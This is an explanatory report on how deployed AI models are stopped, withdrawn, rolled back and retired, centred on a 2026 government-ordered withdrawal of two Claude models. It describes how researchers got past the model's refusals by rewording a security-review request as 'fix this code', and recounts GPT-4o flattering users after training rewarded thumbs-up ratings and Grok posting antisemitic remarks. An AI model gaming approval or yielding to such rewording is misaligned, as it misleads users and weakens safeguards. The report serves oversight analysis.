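# Adding a shutdown capability to AI systems already in use, compared with building it in

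## What it means to stop an AI system that is already in use

Companies run AI models as continuous services, and eventually someone wants one switched off. Someone may have found a security hole, a government may have ordered the shutdown, an agent may be deleting the wrong files, or the developer may need the computers for a newer model. A *stop* is any deliberate interruption of a running AI system, from ending one conversation to removing a model everywhere it runs. Legislators and journalists usually call the mechanism a kill switch, a term they took from machinery. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cite refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process when conditions become hazardous.

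Experts appear to disagree about whether AI has anything comparable. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, which Scientific American published in September 2026, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI calls the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a worldwide one almost impossible. They can both be right because they have different situations in mind. How much of a system a stop can shut down depends on where the model runs, who holds each part of the system, and what people arranged before release. A stop is *built-in* if it was part of the design before release and *retrofitted* if people added it once the system was already in use.

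### The parts of a deployed system

When an AI company decides to stop a model, the model is only one part of what is running. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, defines an AI model as the program that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. It uses the term "AI agent" for AI that makes plans and carries out tasks of several steps with little or no human oversight.

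The developer stores a model as files containing its *weights*, the numbers fixed by training. The weights produce output only when a serving computer loads them and runs a request through them, which engineers call inference. An agent also has a *harness* around the model, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as software scaffolding consisting of a loop that keeps calling the model, tools, guardrails and some management of what the model reads. The harness also holds the *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give access to email accounts, databases and payment services.

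*The Law of Stop* (2026), by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains that a model that "sends an email" only outputs a request, and a program with access to the account then sends the email. That program is conventional software, so someone can halt it by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. The company running the harness can often do all of this after release without changing the model. However, different firms usually control the different parts, and stopping any one part leaves something else running.

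| Part | Who usually controls it | What carries on if only this part stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who has downloaded them | Copies that other computers have already loaded or stored |
| Serving computers | The developer or a cloud partner | The harness, with instructions it has already issued |
| Harness | The company that deploys the agent, or its cloud operator | The model, for everyone else who calls it; a new copy of the harness can start elsewhere |
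| Credentials | The owner of the account or service | Anything the harness can reach with other credentials |
| Connected tools | The deploying company or the tool's operator | The harness, which may retry, pick another tool or take another route |
| Dependent products and people | Customers and users | Their need for whatever the system was doing |

The developer's chief executive therefore commands the first two rows at best. As Perez notes, the harness and the model ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* makes a related point about safeguards: it divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, treats each as a possible point of oversight, and warns that a well-trained model is still open to exploitation through a badly configured harness. (Feldgoise and colleagues carry the list of places to intervene further down,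 to networks and hardware.)

Agents can hand work to sub-agents, which may keep running after the first agent is stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. This works only if the issuer recorded which credential came from which. Without that record, anyone who wants to stop the sub-agents has to find them one at a time.

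### Kinds of stop

The narrowest stop ends a session, meaning one conversation or task. A provider can also suspend a single account. *Withdrawal* removes access to a model at short notice, with or without a plan to restore it. *Rollback* replaces a model or its settings with an earlier version, so the service continues without the troublesome one. Cutting power to the computers running the model is the least selective method, since it also shuts down everything else on those machines.

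Retirement is slower and happens on a timetable. *Deprecation* is the notice that a model will be switched off, and *retirement* is the switching off. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy, customers get at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. These routine procedures show that a developer can turn off a hosted model, but they are a poor guide to how well it could do so within an hour.

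A company that can stop an AI system in one way may not be able to stop it in another, so the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill still in committee in September, lists the kinds of stop separately. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. It would also direct officials to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

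Narrow stops are often harder to improvise than broad ones, because they require a way to tell one use from another. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from its model Claude Fable 5, the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

European law contains both built-in and imposed stops. The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build in a way for a human overseer to interrupt the system, through a stop button or similar procedure. Most of the Act's other stops, such as suspension, withdrawal and recall, come from outside, as Perez points out, and presuppose that someone has the practical means to carry them out. With a hosted model, someone generally does, because every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner runs. The operator can refuse those requests even if nobody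 considered how to stop the system when designing it. A downloaded copy sends no requests to those computers, so the operator cannot stop it this way, even if later ordered to.

### Cutting power or stopping under control

Machine engineers have long distinguished between stopping fast and stopping well. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains them for a robot arm:

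- **Category 0** removes power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- **Category 1** keeps power on while the arm slows along its path, then removes power once it stands still.
- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but leaves power available afterwards.

No category is best for every machine. According to Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, the choice depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. Perez explains that an immediate cut is sometimes wrong for a chemical plant, because its contents are hot, pressurised and often partway through a reaction. Switching everything off at once can cause the gas leak or runaway reaction that the operators wanted to prevent.

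The categories carry over to AI systems fairly well. A category 0 stop kills the harness or cuts power to its server mid-task. A payment may have gone out without the matching entry in the accounts, and Perez warns that a power cut can corrupt the logs investigators will need. In a category 1 stop, the operator refuses new tasks, finishes or cancels the ones in progress, saves the logs, revokes the credentials, and then shuts the machines down. A category 2 stop pauses the agent and keeps its work in memory.

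Unlike a robot arm, a misbehaving agent can use the time it is given to wind down to keep misbehaving. The harness, or other software the agent cannot alter, therefore has to carry out the orderly part of the stop. Where no such software exists, an immediate cut may be better despite the mess it leaves.

### Time, safe state and reversal

Even an immediate cut is not the end of the motion. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warn of hazards while a machine coasts down, and instruct people to stay out of its working zone until it has finished. The software equivalent of coasting is an instruction that has already left for someone else's server. So the *time to stop*, counted from the first sign of trouble until the activity ends, has four terms:

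time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out + time to wind down

People who talk about kill switches tend to think of the third term, the time a system takes to stop once someone triggers the switch, but it can be the smallest. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area subway station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view and the button worked at once, so nearly all of the delay came from the second term, the time taken to decide to press it. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two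 minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest that an operator can shorten the second term years after installing the machine.

An agent keeps acting during each term of the time to stop. If it takes *r* actions a minute and the time to stop is *T* minutes, it completes roughly *r* × *T* actions before it stops. If detection takes an hour and the switch takes one second, a switch twice as fast prevents only half a second's worth of harm. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The damage is complete before the owner notices anything, so no improvement to the switch would have helped.

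A system can also stop quickly without reaching a *safe state*, in which the system, and whatever depends on it, can stay stopped without causing new harm. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same moment in Wuhan, and Fortune (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The cars did not pull over, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), and some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. An outage caused this, but a deliberate stop with the same effect on the cars would have left the passengers no better off, because a car can stand still safely only in some places.

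Other systems depend on a *fallback*, which is whatever takes over when the model stops (another model, simpler software, or people). In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of its drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over days, during which the population has no other supply. The EU Act requires a halt "in a safe state" without defining one, and for an agent, what counts as safe will depend on which part stopped and what the operator preserved.

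A developer can usually reverse a stop if it has kept the model's weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. The House bill would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve weights and telemetry, the records of how the system has been running. Deleting every copy of the weights would make the stop permanent and destroy evidence.

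Shutting down an AI system does not undo what it has already done. Messages have reached their readers, payments have cleared, and databases contain the altered records. Because these effects are in other people's systems, somebody has to reverse each one separately, where reversal is possible at all. An email cannot be unread, and a completed trade can be unwound only slowly, at a cost, and incompletely.

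### Reach: an invented example

*Reach* is the share of running copies or activity that a stop affects. In an example with invented figures, a model has 70% of its use on the developer's own servers, 20% on partner clouds, 8% on customers' own machines under licence, and 2% on leaked copies.

| Who acts | Reach of that actor alone | Still running once the actors above have acted too |
|---|---|---|
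| The developer stops serving the model | 70% | 30% |
| Cloud partners stop serving it | 20% | 10% |
| Customers switch off their copies | 8% | 2% |
| Holders of leaked copies delete them | 2% | 0% |

The developer can stop its 70% on its own authority, provided it makes no exceptions. OpenAI says it may make exceptions for some developers who use its models, letting them arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its official shutdown date.

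For the 20%, who can stop the model depends on which company operates the service, and the cloud's brand doesn't reliably show that. Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry and one of the Claude services on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic's retirement dates apply to both. Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service, sets its own dates for the same models. AWS's *Model lifecycle* policy keeps a model on Bedrock for at least twelve months after launch. These rules cover planned retirements. The partners might well move faster in an emergency, but the developer would have to ask them to.

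For the 8%, the developer can only write to its customers, unless it designed the licensed copies to need regular permission to run (a *lease*). Nobody can send a shutdown order to the last 2%. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* notes that no single company can switch off a model once its weights are public. The same is true of a leaked copy.

Delays further reduce how much use a stop prevents. Suppose the developer needs one hour to stop the model, the partners need twelve, and the customers take several days. By the end of the first day, the stop has reached 90% of use, but the model has still done about 23% of that day's normal work, because 70% of its use continued for one hour, 20% for twelve hours, and the remaining 10% all day.

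The share of use that a developer can shut off also does not measure how much harm it can stop. If one customer's account on the developer's servers is causing all the trouble, suspending that account stops it without affecting other customers. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials ask where an incident originates, and which least disruptive measure would halt it, before they order anything. If a criminal group running a leaked copy is causing the trouble, the developer can shut off the entire 70% of use it controls without stopping the group. Doing so may even make the problem worse, since some of the users it cuts off will look for a copy that still works.

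## Withdrawing a model from the developer's own service

A developer can stop a hosted model by no longer answering customers' requests, often without changing the model. That makes hosted models the easiest kind of AI to stop after release. In June 2026, Anthropic had to stop two of its hosted models at a few hours' notice.

### How a developer switches off a hosted model

Each request includes the name of the model the customer wants and a key that identifies the customer's account. The developer's servers check the key. A routing layer, which is ordinary software between the customers and the models, then looks up the name and forwards the request to a computer that has loaded that model's weights. Customers don't choose the computer and usually can't tell which one answered. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese IT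 company looked up one such name and found that requests using it could go to three groups of American data centres.

The quickest way to stop the model is to remove its entry from the routing layer, or mark it unavailable, so that anyone who requests it gets an error. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a reference page for programmers, lists 404 as the code for something the service cannot find. The weights may still be in memory, ready to run. The Classmethod engineer's test shows that the error reveals little about the model itself. One interface to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, returned a message that Fable 5 did not exist while another interface in the same region was using it to answer requests.

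To stop a single customer, the developer can block the account or revoke its key. On Anthropic's service, a revoked key produces error 401, a key without the necessary permission produces error 403, and other customers notice nothing. Some weeks before the June withdrawal, Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company from Mythos, its restricted model for cybersecurity work, at the request of US officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company did so quickly.

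Diversion is gentler, because the customer still gets an answer, though from a different model. Anthropic built diversion into Fable 5 at launch. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, looked for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. The service passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A developer that already has such a system should be able to divert every request by changing its settings, though a customer whose software was tuned to one model may not want a substitute.

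The most thorough method is to unload the weights from the serving computers' memory. After that, neither a misrouted request nor an engineer with internal access can reach a running copy, and the chips are free for other work. Unloading takes longer to reverse because every computer has to load the files again. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes disabling the models and removing access to them, but doesn't specify whether the weights were unloaded.

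### Requests in progress and copies on other clouds

Refusing new requests that name the model doesn't stop answers already in progress. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and many services send each piece as soon as it is ready, so the developer has to choose between letting these answers finish and cutting them off. Anthropic warns programmers that an error can arrive partway through an answer, after the server has reported success.

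Waiting for requests in progress to finish before withdrawing a model usually causes little delay. Anthropic's client software, which many customers use to send requests, rejects a request for an answer delivered all at once if the estimated time is more than ten minutes. Streamed answers and batches of queued work can run longer. An agent fails the next time it calls the model after the withdrawal, even if it is partway through a task.

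The choice of error code can affect how many requests the developer receives. By default, the same client software automatically retries a request twice if the failure looks temporary, such as a dropped connection or a server fault. A developer that refused requests with a server-fault code could therefore receive three attempts for each request it meant to turn away. The software does not automatically retry after codes such as 404 and 403.

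In June, customers saw a mixture of these methods. Running sessions broke off with errors, according to The State of AI, an industry website. The newsletter Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while requests from other companies' software that named Fable 5 returned errors. Neither is a strong source, but *2026-06-13* (2026), an incident record from the software company GitLab, supports the newsletter's account of errors in other companies' software. People who chose Fable in GitLab's chat got an error and had to pick another model by hand.

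Copies on partner clouds may need a separate instruction. AWS (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to both models, so the withdrawal from Bedrock also depended on Amazon's staff. Anthropic operates the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry, and the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure at the time, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, so the company could refuse requests from Foundry customers itself. Google Cloud's customers also lost access. Other companies had built the model into their products too. For example, GitHub (2026) had added it to Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the release.

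### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version, with the classifiers switched on. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software against attack.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes an account of the method by Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable for a security review. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps,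 turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and they urged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites sources who said that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

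Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on when the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw a model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to do so. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 pm Eastern time in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. The models remained available after that deadline.

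At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls, the rules under which the government licenses transfers of sensitive technology. The company now needed a licence before making either model available abroad, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic posted notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's copy of its status page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its own notice at 9:26 pm, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable. Anthropic's other models kept running.

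### How long the stop took

The reported times fit the four terms of the time to stop as follows.

| Term | From and to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Release on 9 June to Amazon's warning to officials on 11 June | About two days at most |
| Decide | The warning on Thursday to the letter at 5:21 pm on Friday | About a day |
| Carry out | The letter to loss of access at about 10 pm | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
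| Wind down | Last refused request to last unfinished answer | Probably minutes |

The first row is an upper limit, because the time should be counted from when Amazon's researchers first got past the safeguards, which was some time before Jassy's call. The second row is also uncertain, since some reports put Jassy's call to Bessent on Friday. From the 1 pm telephone call, the government took 4 hours 21 minutes to turn its demand into an order, and Anthropic then took about 4 hours 39 minutes to carry it out, for a total of about nine hours.

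Engineering did not take up all of the last stretch, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still discussing the order with Lutnick that evening. Anthropic's notice came about three and a half hours after the letter, and Amazon's came 36 minutes after that. The notices don't show exactly when either company cut off access, but the short gap suggests that bringing in a partner cloud added less than an hour. Anthropic could perhaps have met the 90-minute deadline, because refusing requests that name a particular model takes little work. It chose to argue instead, so the episode did not test whether it could.

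The conditions were also unusually easy. Both models were three days old, and customers who had used Opus 4.8 on Monday could go back to it on Saturday. Few businesses could have rebuilt an important process around Fable 5 in that time. If hospitals or banks had relied on the model for a year, officials would have had to consider what would fail without it, and the second row of the table might have been much longer.

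Anthropic had turned down an informal request, but it obeyed a legal order within hours while publicly disagreeing with it. Its speed does not show what would happen if a developer stalled, went to court first or quietly kept a copy running for favoured customers. Outsiders could see that their own requests failed, but they could not check what was still running inside the company.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals cut off everyone

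The digital policy project CADE points out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. Americans in the United States could in principle have kept using Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell who they were.

Blocking access by country would not have been enough to comply with the order. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", so the order covered a German engineer in Ohio as well as one in Berlin. Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, but the order also applied to citizens of allied countries.

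A developer can cut off a particular group of users only if its records distinguish that group from others. Anthropic could separate requests by model, by account or key, by customer organisation and, through the classifiers, by subject, but none of these categories sorts users by nationality. One company's key may carry requests from employees of a dozen nationalities. If that company sells a product built on the model, the key also carries requests from the product's users, whom Anthropic has never dealt with. If a group might include a barred person whom the developer can't identify, the developer has to cut off the whole group to be sure of complying. Almost any group of Fable's users might have included such a person. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended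 access for all users.

Anthropic could have added a nationality check after release, but it could not have done so that evening. It would have had to collect documents from individual users and persuade business customers to vouch for their staff. In the meantime, it would still have had to shut everyone out and readmit people as they passed. A check added in July would help with the next order of this kind, because complying with an order that takes effect at once requires records that already exist.

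In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would be a heavy burden for a consumer product. Anthropic described the withdrawn product as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a store of that many identity documents would be a target for theft. Nationality may also be the wrong thing to record, because the next order could just as well restrict access by age, profession or employer. Keeping a list of approved organisations is easier, and Anthropic already had one for Mythos 5, but those organisations also employ foreigners.

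Some evidence suggests that a nationality check would have changed little. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of the evening call, in which Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If people familiar with the call remembered it correctly, the government expected a complete withdrawal and used export controls to get one. If Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans, Lutnick might well have written a second letter to stop it. The missing check explains how an order with that wording led to a complete withdrawal, but it doesn't show that the government would have accepted a partial one.

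### The dispute over the order

Officials mainly complained about Anthropic's attitude to the risk. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "rather than dismissing as isolated" what Amazon had found. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an administration official accused Anthropic of distributing the model knowing that someone could get past its safeguards. One version of the government's case, which thezvi considers and rejects, is that the breach was a problem even though Amazon's researchers had extracted only something minor, because they had got past a barrier that was supposed to hold.

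Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that a small breach would still fall short of anything dangerous, and that Amazon's method was a breach of that kind. The company also tested other models on the same material, and every one could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in its own defence. It argued that if findings like this justified a recall, nearly all new releases across the industry would stop. Moussouris, an outside expert to whom Anthropic had given the Amazon report, also thought it described ordinary defensive work.

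Anthropic has the stronger argument about what Amazon found, but it is less clear whether Anthropic should have kept the model running while it argued. thezvi calls the alleged bypass nonsense but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, and then persuaded the White House to change its mind. That approach suits a hosted model because the developer can turn it back on. After the letter, however, Anthropic needed the government's agreement to do so.

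### Turning the models back on

Anthropic removed the models in under five hours, but restoring Fable 5 took more than eighteen days. Technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and by the following Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. These were more than a hundred companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July.

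Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 first because it could readmit named organisations one at a time. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, so it stayed off until the controls ended for everybody.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. By the company's figures, it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during everyday programming. This was a retrofitted stop, and a far narrower one than withdrawal, since it removes only one use of the model. Anthropic could add it in about two weeks partly because the model had launched with classifiers that checked every exchange, a path to an older model, and a rule that let the company keep customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days to study attacks. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials had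 initially demanded that Anthropic either fix the bypass or remove the models. Training and testing a classifier takes longer than 90 minutes, so Anthropic could have met the deadline only by withdrawing the models.

Access through the partner clouds returned unevenly. Anthropic had promised only to re-enable AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Classmethod's engineer tried Bedrock in the early hours of 1 July, US Eastern time, and found Fable 5 listed as active in five regions, up from two in June. Requests through the American route worked. Requests through the worldwide route failed with a server error when sent from Virginia and with an error about data-retention settings when sent from Tokyo. A third interface returned 404 everywhere the engineer tried it. A customer who had tried only that interface might have concluded that Amazon was still withholding the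 model. For the same reason, an error on one route does not prove that a withdrawal is complete, because other routes may still work.

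## Rolling back and retiring models that people depend on

A model in service for a year is harder to remove than the three-day-old Fable 5, because companies have tuned software to its quirks and some people have grown attached to it. Developers still remove such models several times a year, and occasionally they reverse an update that hundreds of millions of people are using. In both cases they switch off one model by moving its users to another.

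### What a rollback needs

To be able to roll back an update, a developer has to store the old weights, and the settings that went with them, before releasing the update. Nobody can recover the old weights from the new ones, because training can't be reversed.

The old version also has to work with everything that has changed around it. Between versions, a developer may rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, or change how the model formats tool calls. Even small differences can break a customer's software. For example, older Claude models accepted requests that changed "temperature", a setting for how random the answers are, from its default value, but Anthropic warns that Claude 4.7 and later models reject them. Users may also depend on a version for its features. When OpenAI removed canvas, its workspace for writing and coding, from GPT-5.5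 in May 2026, paying users who wanted it had to use older models, and could do so only until OpenAI retired them.

The developer then has to move traffic back to the old version, usually in stages. The routing layer sends it a small share of requests, and engineers check for errors before increasing the share. Meanwhile, computers that were running the new version have to load the old one without leaving the service short of capacity. Staging makes the rollback safer but slower, and the faulty version keeps answering some users until the last stage.

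Rolling back a setting is simpler, but someone still has to notice that it is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 10 January 2026 accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of one ChatGPT model. OpenAI restored the old value on 4 February, 25 days later. Most of the delay probably came from detecting the error, since loading weights was not the obstacle.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

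In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model also endorsed harmful statements.

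According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

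The episode lasted about five days, and detecting the problem took about three of them. OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt, which only partly fixed the problem, and removed the faulty version through a rollback that took a day. If OpenAI moved the traffic at an even pace, the faulty version still answered about half of that day's messages.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it on the strength of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

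User approval seems to have both contributed to the fault and helped to hide it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's user trials also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in them.

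Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. These measures should help it catch a bad update sooner, but they don't shorten the rollback itself, which took 24 hours.

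A rollback restores the old version's faults as well as its strengths, and this one did not give users a model free of flattery. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, and staff had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy for some time before the update.

Automated monitoring can speed up detection when the developer knows what to look for. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of answers. Counting content flags might not have caught the GPT-4o problem, because flattery rarely breaks a content rule.

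### Grok and the instructions around a model

Sometimes the fault is in the software around a model rather than in its weights. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a change to the software that fed instructions to the bot, which had been active for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. Outdated instructions had encouraged Grok to be blunt, to disregard whether it offended people, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist.

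xAI removed the outdated code and reworked the system around it, so it did not have to restore an earlier model. OpenAI's change to its system prompt was a similar kind of repair, but there the sycophancy was in the weights and new instructions could only dampen it. A developer needs to know which part is at fault before choosing what to roll back. It therefore has to keep old versions of its prompts and software as well as its weights, with a record of which ones ran together.

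Grok's faults were also easier to notice because it posted its answers in public. ChatGPT flattered users in private conversations, and many of them presumably enjoyed it.

### How developers retire a model

A developer retiring a model first finds out who still uses it. Customers' software can request a model by a pinned name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which refers to one dated version, or by a moving name, often ending in "latest", which the developer can point at a newer version at any time. Pinning protects customers from unexpected changes in behaviour, but if the developer rolls back only the moving name, customers pinned to the faulty version will keep using it.

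When customers reach a model through a name such as "latest", the provider can switch that name to a newer model before the old one's official retirement date. According to ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, but some customers had been using its successor since 6 March, when Google switched the "latest" name to it.

Cloud companies can also upgrade customers' models automatically. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, recommends that customers switch before the retirement date and notes that some models have no deprecation period. According to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker of such notices, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to start on 9 March 2026, three weeks before it retired them. Automatic upgrades prevent outages, but they can leave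 a customer's software running on a model the customer has never tested.

The amount of notice customers get before a model is retired varies widely. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists a retirement date beside each stable model's release date, so customers know early how long they are likely to have. DigitalOcean, a cloud host that offers models from several developers, gives 14 days' notice and hides the model from its control panel for the last seven. For models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, it may follow the developer's own schedule instead.

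| Service | Notice under its policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | At least 6 months (about 180 days) | GPT-5: 183 days |
| OpenAI, specialised and image models | At least 3 months (about 90 days) | GPT-Image-2: 92 days |
| OpenAI, preview models | May be as short as 14 days | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: 88 days |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
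| Google Cloud, stable models | Date listed alongside the release date | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 365 days after release |
| Google, preview models | At least 14 days, according to ModelsLab | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Hidden from the control panel after 7 days |

Google has also given fairly short notice for models that were not previews. It announced the end of its Imagen 4 image models 63 days ahead, according to Google's list of changes as reproduced in Tech Dev Notes (2026).

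Developers don't always keep to these minimums. Google's 11 days fell short of its two weeks. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o for software developers on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half of the six months in its policy for general models. OpenAI's list of retirements gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. Short notice inconveniences customers who planned around the policy. It also suggests that the notice period would not delay a developer that urgently wanted to stop a model.

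Anthropic's record is more consistent, although its notice periods have changed. It gave 63 days' notice for its first retirements in 2024 and about six months for those it announced in the first half of 2025. Every notice period since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Customers can download a record of their use, sorted by API key and model, to find software that still calls a retiring model. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own service, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

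When OpenAI retires a model, it shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions on the same schedule. A customer that wants the same specialised behaviour has to repeat the training on a newer model.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o and seven other models from each ChatGPT account as that account received the new model. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, wrote that there was "no deprecation period at all", although developers could still use the older models through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs send requests.

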